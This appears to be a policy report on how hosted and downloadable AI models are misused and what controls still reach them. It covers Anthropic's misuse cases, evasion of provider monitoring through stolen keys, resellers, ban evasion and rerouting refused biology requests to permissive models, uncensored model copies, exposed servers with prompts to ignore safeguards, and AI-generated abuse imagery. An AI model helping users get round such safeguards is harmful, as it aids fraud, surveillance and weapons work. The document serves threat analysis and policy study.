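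In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, attacked European political parties, think tanks and media, targeting 42 organisations and getting into at least 14. From one of these, a campaign platform, the activist stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist then combined the stolen data with older leaks and built a site where visitors could search by name for people connected with a political movement.

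Fraud needed less technical skill. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 characters played by Claude talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio also paid real people to make video calls, to convince suspicious customers that the characters were real.

The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and deceptive emails, all of which defenders had seen before, and the model did work that would otherwise have taken a team. This fits the argument that models ease a labour shortage in hacking. But Anthropic never saw the same people try the same attacks without a model, so it had to judge how much Claude helped rather than measure it.

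### Governments and unclear cases

States or their contractors were behind many of the other operations. A Russian-speaking operator, whose methods match those of a known state espionage group, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on the service's own computers with a local model, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant stopped the design work but not the surveillance.

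Some cases fit neither group. A team in Russia, probably freelancers, wrote software for a swarm of attack drones. The team claimed to have funding from the defence ministry, but Anthropic couldn't verify the claim. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The Houthi movement governs much of that region without international recognition. The cell test-fired one rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude why.

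Investigators used to treat advanced methods as a sign that a government was involved. Anthropic says they no longer can, because one person with a capable model can now run a campaign against many victims at once. Totals that combine state and non-state misuse are therefore a poor guide to what criminals and terrorists do, and the two kinds of misuse are getting harder to separate.

### The 832 banned accounts

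*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so it leaves out many bans. Most of the account holders wanted help preparing attacks. Claude was used to develop malware by 560 of them (67%), but only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, which happens late in an attack.

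The three researchers, all from Anthropic, also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share rated medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

The score adds marks for the person's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. Estimates of expected harm multiply such factors instead. Someone who writes working malware but never uses it causes no harm, yet the account can still get a high score, because Anthropic wants to notice such people early. A rise in the scores therefore doesn't mean damage rose by the same amount.

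The 832 accounts do not necessarily represent 832 criminals. One person can hold several accounts, and in the later report two linked Iranian units shared 16. The sample also includes at least one suspected state campaign, an espionage operation that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 and that received the maximum score.

### Five biological cases

Anthropic also published five cases in which researchers used its models for work that could support biological weapons. It calls the researchers working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. It linked four of the cases to military or state-supported research, so the cases are weak evidence about terrorists or lone attackers.

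In the first case, a filter blocked a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters confined this person to its weakest models, and the company judged the help was mainly clerical.

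In the third case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on viruses of the smallpox family. The filter let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. In the other two cases, researchers used Claude to design or alter toxins, mostly with medical aims. One researcher told Claude to keep the identity of the substances vague in official progress reports.

A better filter would not have resolved these cases, because the same experiment can help a vaccine developer and someone who wants a more dangerous virus, and the request reads the same either way. Anthropic concludes that developers should offer their most capable biology models only to users whose identity and institution they have checked. A company that controls access to its models could do this, but the developer of a downloadable model can't check who uses it.

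None of the cases shows that anybody made a weapon. A grant application is not evidence of a laboratory result, and applications for ordinary medical research are very similar. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers hostile, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### How misuse gets past a provider's monitoring

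A hosted provider's records are only as reliable as the account details behind them. Companies that build products on Claude use keys, long passwords that let their software send requests that are billed to them. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and one key stolen by a ShinyHunters affiliate worked for about three weeks. During that time, the provider's records pointed to the victim, and the thief paid nothing.

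Resellers hide users in a similar way. They open accounts under false names, or buy stolen ones, and sell access to people the provider would turn away. The smallpox-family application came through a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who all appeared to Anthropic as one account. Together they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Some resellers also cheat their customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, but sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

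Users often get around bans. The mosquito-borne virus application came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities. Much of the traffic ran through a service that had promised not to store what users wrote, so investigators had less to read.

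The platform's developer then set up the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer described the problem as excessive refusals. Anthropic doesn't say whether the other models were open-weight, so this isn't a confirmed case of misuse of a downloadable model. Either way, Anthropic's filter kept its own model from answering, but the scientist may have got an answer from another model, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

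Monitoring still had some effect in these cases. A blocked request led Anthropic to the platform, the bird flu researcher had to use weaker models, and the operator lost time and accounts. If the same scientists had used a downloaded model from the start, no company would have had a blocked request to investigate.

Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI of secretly passing almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presenting the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic would therefore have accidentally seen requests from people who thought they were using Kimi. One of these customers had uploaded surveillance footage of a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic competes with Moonshot AI and wants action against distillation, so the accusation needs independent confirmation. Even if true, it concerns people who used Moonshot's own service, not a downloaded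 copy of Kimi.

### Modified copies in public repositories

Researchers have no logs of how people use downloaded models, so they have to look for indirect signs of misuse. The easiest signs to count are modified copies of the models. In July 2026, more than 6,500 models in public repositories had certain tags that uploaders use for copies modified not to refuse requests. In late September, more than 29,000 repositories advertised their models as uncensored or free of safeguards.

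Some growth between July and September is likely, but the more than fourfold difference between the two figures doesn't measure it, because they were counted in different ways. Uploaders choose their own tags, and many choose none, so a count of a few tags misses copies that a broader count of advertised models includes. The broader count can also include the same model many times. If one person removes a model's refusals and five others each upload it in three compressed sizes, the count rises by 15 repositories, though there is still only one modified model.

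Neither figure measures harm. An advertised copy may still refuse requests, or may work too badly for anyone to want it. People download such models to write violent fiction, test their own company's security or study how refusals work, as well as to commit crimes. Low figures would not rule out harm either, because a criminal needs only one good copy.

### Private servers left open to the internet

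Some people who run a model on their own computer leave it reachable from the internet, where strangers can use it too. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reports finding 175,108 machines running Ollama, a popular free program for using downloaded models, in 130 countries over 293 days. Researchers from the security company SentinelOne did the work with Censys, a company that scans the internet.

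Most of these machines were online only intermittently. The researchers saw 36% of them only once, while a stable group of about 23,000, or 13%, accounted for roughly three quarters of all sightings. Nearly half of the machines had models that could operate other software, for example by running programs or fetching files. On such a machine, a stranger might gain access to the owner's data as well as the model.

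At least 201 machines, about one in 870, ran a model with standing instructions to ignore its safeguards. The real number is probably higher, because the researchers could read only the instructions that were exposed. But these instructions do not change the model's weights, and the owners may have had harmless reasons for them.

SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use these machines to write spam or deceptive emails at the owner's expense, though it did not observe them doing so. This would be similar to using a stolen key, except that no provider would notice unusual activity and cancel the access. The models are also small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights, which is enough to write a convincing email but far smaller than the models that do best in hacking tests.

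Attackers look for servers that run AI models. GreyNoise, a security company that sells protection against such attacks, reports in *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* (2026) that its decoy servers recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. In one campaign, the attackers tried to make the servers connect to computers under their control. The sessions are evidence of probing, but they don't show what the attackers would have asked the models to do.

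A scan like this finds careless owners more easily than criminals. Someone who runs a model to plan an attack has good reason to keep it off the internet, and would not appear among the 175,108 the scan found.

### Child sexual abuse imagery

The best-documented criminal use of adapted open models is the production of child sexual abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation with legal permission to find and assess such material, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. The foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open models as offenders' "tool of choice", because they run offline and nobody moderates what users ask for.

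Members of some offender forums tell one another to avoid hosted services, which they fear could identify them. Some forums ban people who use these services. In December 2025, analysts examined one forum where members could obtain 202 modified models, including some made to produce likenesses of identified victims of abuse. Anyone with such a model can make new images of these victims, so the harm to them continues years after the original crime.

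The figures below come from the foundation's publications and the press. The foundation's web page *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a combined total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025. The number of still images in 2024 can be calculated from this total by subtraction.

| AI-generated material assessed as criminal | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
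| Reports containing it | 193 | 491 | No figure |
| Still images | About 7,000 | Over 4,500 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | No figure |

The number of criminal AI-generated videos rose more than 260-fold in a year, and 65% of those from 2025 fell into the most severe category in British law, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. The foundation thinks the release of several open video models in 2025 may have contributed, and its analysts saw offenders start using these models immediately.

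The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026) reports more AI-generated still images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the half-year figure as 6,310. The number had fallen by about a third between 2024 and 2025, possibly because offenders turned to video, so the half-year figure is still slightly below the total for 2024.

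The totals also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. Reports contained an average of about 36 images or videos in 2024 and about 16 in 2025, so a few large collections can change a year's total considerably. The totals combine material from chatbot sites and other services with material from models that offenders run themselves, so they don't measure how much open models alone contributed, though the forum discussions leave little doubt that offenders rely on these models.

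Using AI to make child sexual abuse images is easier to document than most crimes because the images are themselves evidence. Offenders share and sell them, and an analyst who finds one knows that a crime has taken place, even without knowing who committed it or where. By contrast, a person who asks a private model about explosives does not need to show the output to anyone. Even with images, the Internet Watch Foundation says that it cannot see a substantial part of the material, which is on private devices and in encrypted exchanges.

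### PromptLock

In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had found the first known ransomware to use an AI model. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. This program, which ESET named PromptLock, used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to write parts of its code during an attack. OpenAI had published the model's weights only three weeks earlier, so criminals appeared to have started using a new open-weight model in malware almost immediately.

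Researchers at New York University then recognised the program as their own. They had built it to study how such an attack might work and had uploaded it to a public site that checks files for malware, where ESET found it. No criminals were involved, and nobody was attacked. ESET had said from the start that the program looked like an unfinished prototype, but many headlines left that out.

The researchers showed that an open-weight model could play this part in an attack, but not that criminals were using one this way. If the university team had stayed silent, PromptLock might still appear in lists of real cases. Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a criminal's early test as a research project.

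### Terrorist plots

Tech Against Terrorism counts plots and attacks in which someone used AI for practical help. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30, involving at least 11 AI tools. More than 70 people died in those attacks. Some of the attackers would probably have killed as many people without AI, but the count can't show how many attackers this applies to.

The organisation has found almost no terrorist use of modified models, possibly because terrorists rarely need them. In its pilot test, models with their safety training intact often helped users who claimed to be researchers. Someone who gets such help from a familiar chatbot may see no reason to install a modified model.

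It is also possible that terrorists use modified models and nobody finds out. The count relies largely on arrests and prosecutions, which lag behind events by months or years, so it would have missed most plotters who began using a downloaded model in 2026.

### Why private misuse rarely comes to light

A provider can notice misuse of a hosted model, but outsiders usually learn about misuse of a downloaded one only if police make an arrest or seize a computer, or if the user boasts about it. Because of this selection effect, known cases overrepresent hosted models.

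Suppose that a share *q* of all AI-assisted plotters use a modified model on their own hardware, and that such a plotter is *r* times as likely to come to light as one who uses a hosted service. The share of modified models among the known cases is then

qr ÷ (qr + 1 − q)

With invented figures of 30% for *q* and 0.1 for *r*, this gives 0.03 ÷ 0.73, or about 4%. A list of 30 known cases should then include only one or two that involved a modified model, and there is a 28% chance it would include none. If both kinds of plotter were equally likely to come to light, the list should include about nine such cases, and it would be almost impossible for it to include none. So if almost no known cases involve a modified model, it could be because almost nobody uses one, or because nearly a third of plotters do but they rarely come to light.

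Nobody knows the true value of *r*, and it may be higher than 0.1 for terrorism. Many plotters are caught because of an informant, a purchase or a message to a friend, whichever model they use. Once police have the computer, a model file of several gigabytes is easy to find if they look for it and can unlock the disk. For fraudsters who never attract police attention, *r* could be far lower.

Claims about using or selling AI models are less reliable evidence of misuse than seized material. The Islamic State supporter who recommended local models in a chat forum may never have used one, and criminals who sell "uncensored" AI services have an incentive to exaggerate. Even paying customers may not know which model they are using, as with the reseller that passed off another model as Claude.

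The hosted cases contain one indirect sign that hackers found downloaded models less attractive. ShinyHunters affiliates and the French-speaking activist could have used a free open-weight model in private, but they stole keys for Claude instead. This suggests that they thought the difference in ability was worth the risk. But Anthropic sees only those who chose Claude, and much of the activity it describes took place before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were available to download. A hacker making the same choice in late 2026 would have better free models available.

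The lack of known cases is also stronger evidence of absence for some harms than for others. If someone used a downloaded model to kill thousands of people, the attack would be obvious even if the model's role was not, so it is safe to say that nobody has done this. We can be much less confident that few people have used one to plan an attack they later abandoned, or to write emails for an ordinary fraud, because neither would leave a trace that points to the model.

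## What laws, platforms and other controls can still reach after release

Someone who misuses a downloaded model in private still depends on other people. A developer had to publish the weights and a website had to store them. If the model is large, the user probably rents the computers that run it. A biological attack requires materials, and a cyberattack requires a victim with a gap in its defences. Governments and companies can act at each of these points, though action at any one of them will miss some people who misuse models.

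### The decision to publish

A developer that keeps its weights private denies them to every misuser, but it can't stop a competitor from publishing an equally capable model. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety testing. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. Misusers would soon have had alternatives even if OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss.

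By late 2026 some Chinese developers had become more cautious. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release. Alibaba may also have had a commercial reason, because a company that keeps its weights can charge everyone for access. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on China argue in a joint report (2026) that Chinese developers have begun to make money from the users they attracted with free models.

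Staged access gives outsiders time to test a model, but nobody has to act on the results. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights on the planned date, although British and American testers had found that the model could attack weakly defended company networks.

### Voluntary review in the United States

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before wider release. The order does not require a licence or permit (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). In May, Trump had postponed signing a broader version.

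The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the order doesn't define which models it covers, that the assessment is classified, and that developers will learn the results only "as appropriate". The government also has no deadline for replying. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tested models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

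Those 30 days are more valuable to an open-weight developer than to a hosted model's developer, who can still correct mistakes later. But a developer that expects a bad result can decline the review, and one based abroad has little reason to ask for it. Because the assessments are classified, outsiders can't tell whether the review has changed any release.

A draft Senate bill would go much further by giving the government power to block unsafe models, imposing a duty of care on AI companies and overriding state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Its prospects are uncertain because Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may act before Congress.

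### The European and state laws

The EU AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers who publish the weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for businesses that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that requires some users to sign a separate commercial agreement doesn't count as free and open-source. Kimi K3's licence has such a clause for large hosting companies, so K3 probably doesn't qualify for the exemption.

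The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them against attack, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can also demand that a developer withdraw or recall a model. The developer could take down its own files but could not delete other people's copies. According to Özcan and colleagues, the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the law acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and encourages their developers to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning those who build on the model.

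The limit leaves out some capable models. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. If each processor averaged 400 trillion operations a second, an assumed but plausible rate, the total was

2.1 million × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

or less than a third of the limit. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but it has to make the case for doing so.

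Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For gpt-oss-120b, that would be about 700,000 processor-hours, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour. Removing a model's refusals costs a tiny fraction of that. The rule therefore exempts a hospital that adapts a model to its own records, but also nearly everyone who publishes a copy without safeguards.

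California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Developers that exceed it and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires developers to get permission before publishing weights.

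Both state laws could apply to a foreign company that does business in the state, though they would be hard to enforce if the company had no office or assets in the country. So far the computation threshold has mattered more than the difficulty of enforcement. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that put the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is twice the European threshold but a fifth of the Californian one.

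### China's draft export rule

Most leading open-weight models come from China, so Chinese law could reach developers that American and European regulators struggle to influence. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. The commerce ministry cited the risk that "non-state actors or malicious entities" would misuse them, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

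The draft would require developers to get a licence to export a model's core technology, including its weights, if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion weights, or ranks among the world's ten best on any of several measures. According to ChinaTalk, meeting any one of these criteria is enough, while The Straits Times links the size limit to training on data that China considers important for national security. Exporters have had to register such technology since the day of the announcement.

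The draft exempts technology already in the public domain, and the government promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, but they have been public since July. ChinaTalk observes that developers have an incentive to publish large models before the rule becomes final, or to keep new ones just under two trillion weights.

The draft would also ban exports of certain AI technology for writing and disguising malicious code. The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the scope of the controlled technologies and the registration duty as unsettled. The comment period closed on November 15, and in early December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the changes a proposal. Whether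 the changes restrain open-weight releases will depend on how freely officials grant licences.

| Rule | Models covered | Main duty of an open-weight developer | Developers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | No defined standard | None; the developer may ask for a review | May take part |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models; stricter above 10²⁵ operations | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports above the limit | Bound if they offer the model in the EU |
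| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Published safety plan, risk summary and incident reports | Bound if they do business there, but hard to enforce |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar to California | Similar, with faster incident reports | Similar to California |
| Chinese draft | Very large or leading models | Export licence, possibly automatic | Chinese technology only |

### Public repositories

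*Economies of Open Intelligence* tracked 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads on Hugging Face. Because so many downloads go through the site, removing a model from it may keep casual users from finding that model.

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, that in early October 2026 the company removed a modified copy of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. Other models with similar descriptions stayed up, as did another modified GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, which people could download after accepting certain conditions. Hugging Face didn't tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed only one model.

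The policy is hard to apply because it depends on a model's purpose, which an uploader can disguise by changing the description. Testing what each model can do would be harder to evade, but expensive for every upload.

Enforcement has been incomplete even where the rule is clearer. Hugging Face bans sexual content made without consent, but in June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that the site hosted downloadable tools for making sexual images of prominent American politicians.

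Removed models can also reappear on other sites. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. It gave uploaders some notice, and users organised to save the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had moved thousands of them to Hugging Face. A sudden removal would have left less time for copying, but it would also have given honest uploaders no chance to object.

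### Inference providers and cloud companies

Inference providers can cut off people who couldn't run a large model themselves, but only if every provider acts. If 20 companies offer a model and each independently has a 90% chance of dropping it after a warning, the chance that all of them do is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

Some officials and politicians in Washington want to restrict access to Chinese models. According to Lawfare, proposals include making companies liable for hosting them, and the Treasury Secretary has said that sanctions are "on the table". Liability would give hosts a strong reason to drop these models. It would cover harmless Chinese models as well as dangerous ones, but not equally dangerous American models. The loss to ordinary customers could be large, since Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the text that OpenRouter processed in mid-2026, according to National Law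 Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could assist cyberattacks. Such a rule would miss Americans and anyone who only runs a finished model or makes a small change to one. Identity checks on all customers would catch more people but reduce privacy, and a criminal could still use a stolen identity or a cloud company abroad.

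The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) also describes congressional interest in limiting remote access to advanced processors. The aim is to keep Chinese organisations from renting chips they are barred from buying. Such limits could hinder someone trying to run the largest models from abroad, but they would not affect a small model on a home computer.

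### Export controls

Export controls let a government decide who abroad may receive a technology. American rules generally don't apply to information that its owner has already published. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the exclusion of open models because it left most open-source development outside the system. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it.

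The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was also an export control. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is unsettled whether a provider "exports" anything when it answers a foreign user's prompt. Export controls on published weights face a more basic practical problem, because nobody has to ask the developer for anything.

Khawam (2026) argues in the Lawfare article *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is published, "but only at the right chokepoints". The companies that host large models and rent out processors are plausible chokepoints, since they continue to deal with users after the developer has lost control. People who run a model on a home computer don't depend on any such company. Just Security, a journal of law and security policy, adds that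 export controls on open models would do little about domestic misuse and would force developers to check every recipient's identity, which would end open access.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the United States had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist over distillation. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that in November the House committees recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Such a ban might protect agencies from hidden faults in the models they use, but it would not stop an attacker from using a Chinese model against them.

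### Criminal law on users

Criminal law applies equally to someone running a private copy of a model and to a customer of a hosted service. British law has long made it a crime to make or possess an indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child. Someone who generates such an image at home commits an offence even if nobody else sees it.

A 2011 EU directive also requires member states to punish the production and distribution of realistic sexual images of children. But it lets them exempt people who make such images only for private use, if no abuse material of real children was used to make them and there is no risk that the images will spread. Prosecutors may find it hard to apply the first condition to images made with an AI model, because they would have to establish what the model's training data contained.

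Some laws also cover the tools. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 proposed up to five years in prison for possessing or supplying an AI model adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. Under such an offence, police who find the model don't have to prove that its owner used it. According to Transformer, by June 2026 Britain had passed a ban on distributing tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, but had not yet brought it into force.

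Prosecutions show that these laws can reach people who use AI on their own computers. In 2024 a court in Bolton sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for offences that included using commercial software with AI features to turn photographs of real children into abuse images. He had offered to make images for an undercover officer. Offenders who keep their images to themselves are much harder to find. The Internet Watch Foundation's rising count of AI-generated videos suggests that the threat of prison has failed to deter many offenders, though nobody knows how many more offenders there would be without it.

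Existing laws against hacking, fraud and terrorism apply whether or not the offender used AI. The June executive order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Prosecution usually comes after the harm, and criminals in countries that refuse to extradite them may never be prosecuted.

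### DNA orders, materials and software repair

Several controls work even when nobody knows which model an attacker used. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check the customer. Many already do so voluntarily, and Özcan and colleagues call for stricter screening as AI spreads expert knowledge. Screening misses anyone who already has the organism or can make DNA without a supplier that screens orders.

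Tests of DNA screening have given mixed results. Researchers at MIT reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 DNA suppliers had shipped them fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. A Microsoft-led study in 2025 found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. The researchers and the software's makers then developed a correction that caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. Suppliers that install it are better able to catch such sequences, even when a customer designed them with a private copy of a model.

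Governments also control dangerous organisms, toxic chemicals and ingredients for explosives. In the EU, businesses must report suspicious purchases of certain explosive ingredients within 24 hours. These rules stop some people who have instructions but no supplies, though a buyer with a plausible reason may get through. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, bought chemicals through companies it controlled. Badly designed rules can also do harm. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that American export rules meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger.

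Fixing software flaws protects potential victims whether the attacker uses a hosted model, a private copy or no AI at all. Ding and Anderson report that Z.AI warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights. The June order also creates a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime Of Frontier AI Models* (2026). A warning helps only if the software's maker can write a fix and the user installs it. If 1,000 hospitals ran a faulty program and half of those still exposed installed the fix every two weeks, about 60 would remain vulnerable after eight weeks.

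Ordinary policing, which doesn't depend on an AI company's records, may catch some of the attackers whom these measures miss.

### One dangerous model and three users

Suppose an American company publishes an open-weight model on March 1. On April 1, outside researchers discover that a modified copy can reliably break into a records system that many hospitals use. Three extortionists already have access to modified copies. One uses a copy through an inference provider, another has installed one on rented cloud computers, and the third runs one on his own machine.

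| Control | Customer of the inference provider | Renter of cloud computers | Owner of a private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and government review before release | Could have delayed access, but missed the danger | Same | Same |
| Developer withdraws the weights and reports the incident | No effect until the provider acts | Keeps his copy | Keeps his copy |
| Repository removes the model and modified copies | No effect if the provider has the files | Keeps his copy | Keeps his copy |
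| Inference provider drops or filters the model | Loses access there, but can look for another host | No effect | No effect |
| Cloud company checks customers or closes accounts | Affected only if the provider rents its computers there | Loses the computers if the company identifies him | No effect |
| Export order | Could lose access if he is abroad | Could lose the rental if he is abroad | No effect on the copy |
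| Criminal law and policing | Provider's records may identify him | Billing records may identify him | Police need evidence from elsewhere |
| Hospital repairs its software | This attack fails | This attack fails | This attack fails |

The provider can act against the extortionist on April 1, using his account details and any text it has kept. If it withdraws the model, a hospital that legitimately uses it to summarise discharge letters also loses access, unless the provider can separate the two uses. The extortionist may find another provider by evening, but the first one has his payment details, and police can ask for them if he attacks a hospital.

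If an extortionist runs a downloaded model on a rented computer, a warning about the model won't help the cloud company find that customer among thousands of accounts unless the company inspects customers' files, which would invade all its customers' privacy. If a hospital traces an attack to the rented computer, the company can shut it down, but by then the extortionist may have copied the model to another company's computers.

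Nothing that the developer, Hugging Face or a cloud company does on April 1 affects the man with the private copy. If the maker of the records system releases a fix on April 15, the man can still attack hospitals that haven't installed it, and police would have to trace him through the attack.

If the researchers had found that the model could help someone make a dangerous virus, the software fix would be irrelevant, and all three users would need biological materials. A supplier that screens DNA orders could stop any of them, including the owner of the private copy. But no fix could protect the public within two weeks, so supply controls would have to keep working for much longer.

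### What each policy would cost

One position is that governments should place no special limits on open-weight releases. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* recommends preserving a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely, and abandoning export controls that fail. Another article in Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would send universities, start-ups and governments to Chinese models. These groups can rarely afford to train a leading model, and many can't rely entirely on expensive hosted ones. The drawback of this policy is that if any developer makes a serious mistake, the model stays in circulation. Police and possible victims then have to deal with the consequences, though they had no say in the release.

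Capability thresholds would leave most models unregulated and restrict those that testers judge dangerous. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* rejects a ban but argues that open-weight developers should have to reduce risks as other developers do. Özcan and colleagues propose stricter conditions as models grow more capable, with some weights available only to verified users for approved purposes. An unaffiliated researcher would then lose access to a model that a large laboratory could still obtain. Verified users could also leak the weights, so the scheme would have to protect every copy.

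Regulators would have to choose what to measure. Computation and size are easy to measure but poor indicators of danger, whereas tests of dangerous abilities are slower and easier to dispute. A low threshold would block models that help vaccine researchers or hospital security teams, while a high one might allow a dangerous release. American regulators could also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but argues that any licensing system should still include protections for free expression.

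A delayed release would give developers and defenders time to find problems before anyone can download the model. In the invented example of a release that adds 0.2 successful attacks a year, a six-month delay would prevent 0.1 attacks, or about 0.03 if a rival published an equally capable model after two months. Everyone with a legitimate use would have to wait six months, use an older model or pay for a hosted one. At the prices Capgemini reported for 2026, the same amount of text would cost nearly eight times as much on a closed model as on an open one. Organisations that can't send confidential data to an outside company might not be able to use a hosted model.

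Governments can instead spend more on defence, such as DNA screening, faster software repair and public health. These measures would help against models that people have already downloaded, and most would be useful even if nobody misused AI. They would take years to build, and the cost would fall largely on taxpayers and on hospitals and companies that did not publish the models. A hospital with an old scanner that can't run current software might have to replace the machine or disconnect it from the network, and would remain exposed to known flaws until it could afford to do so.
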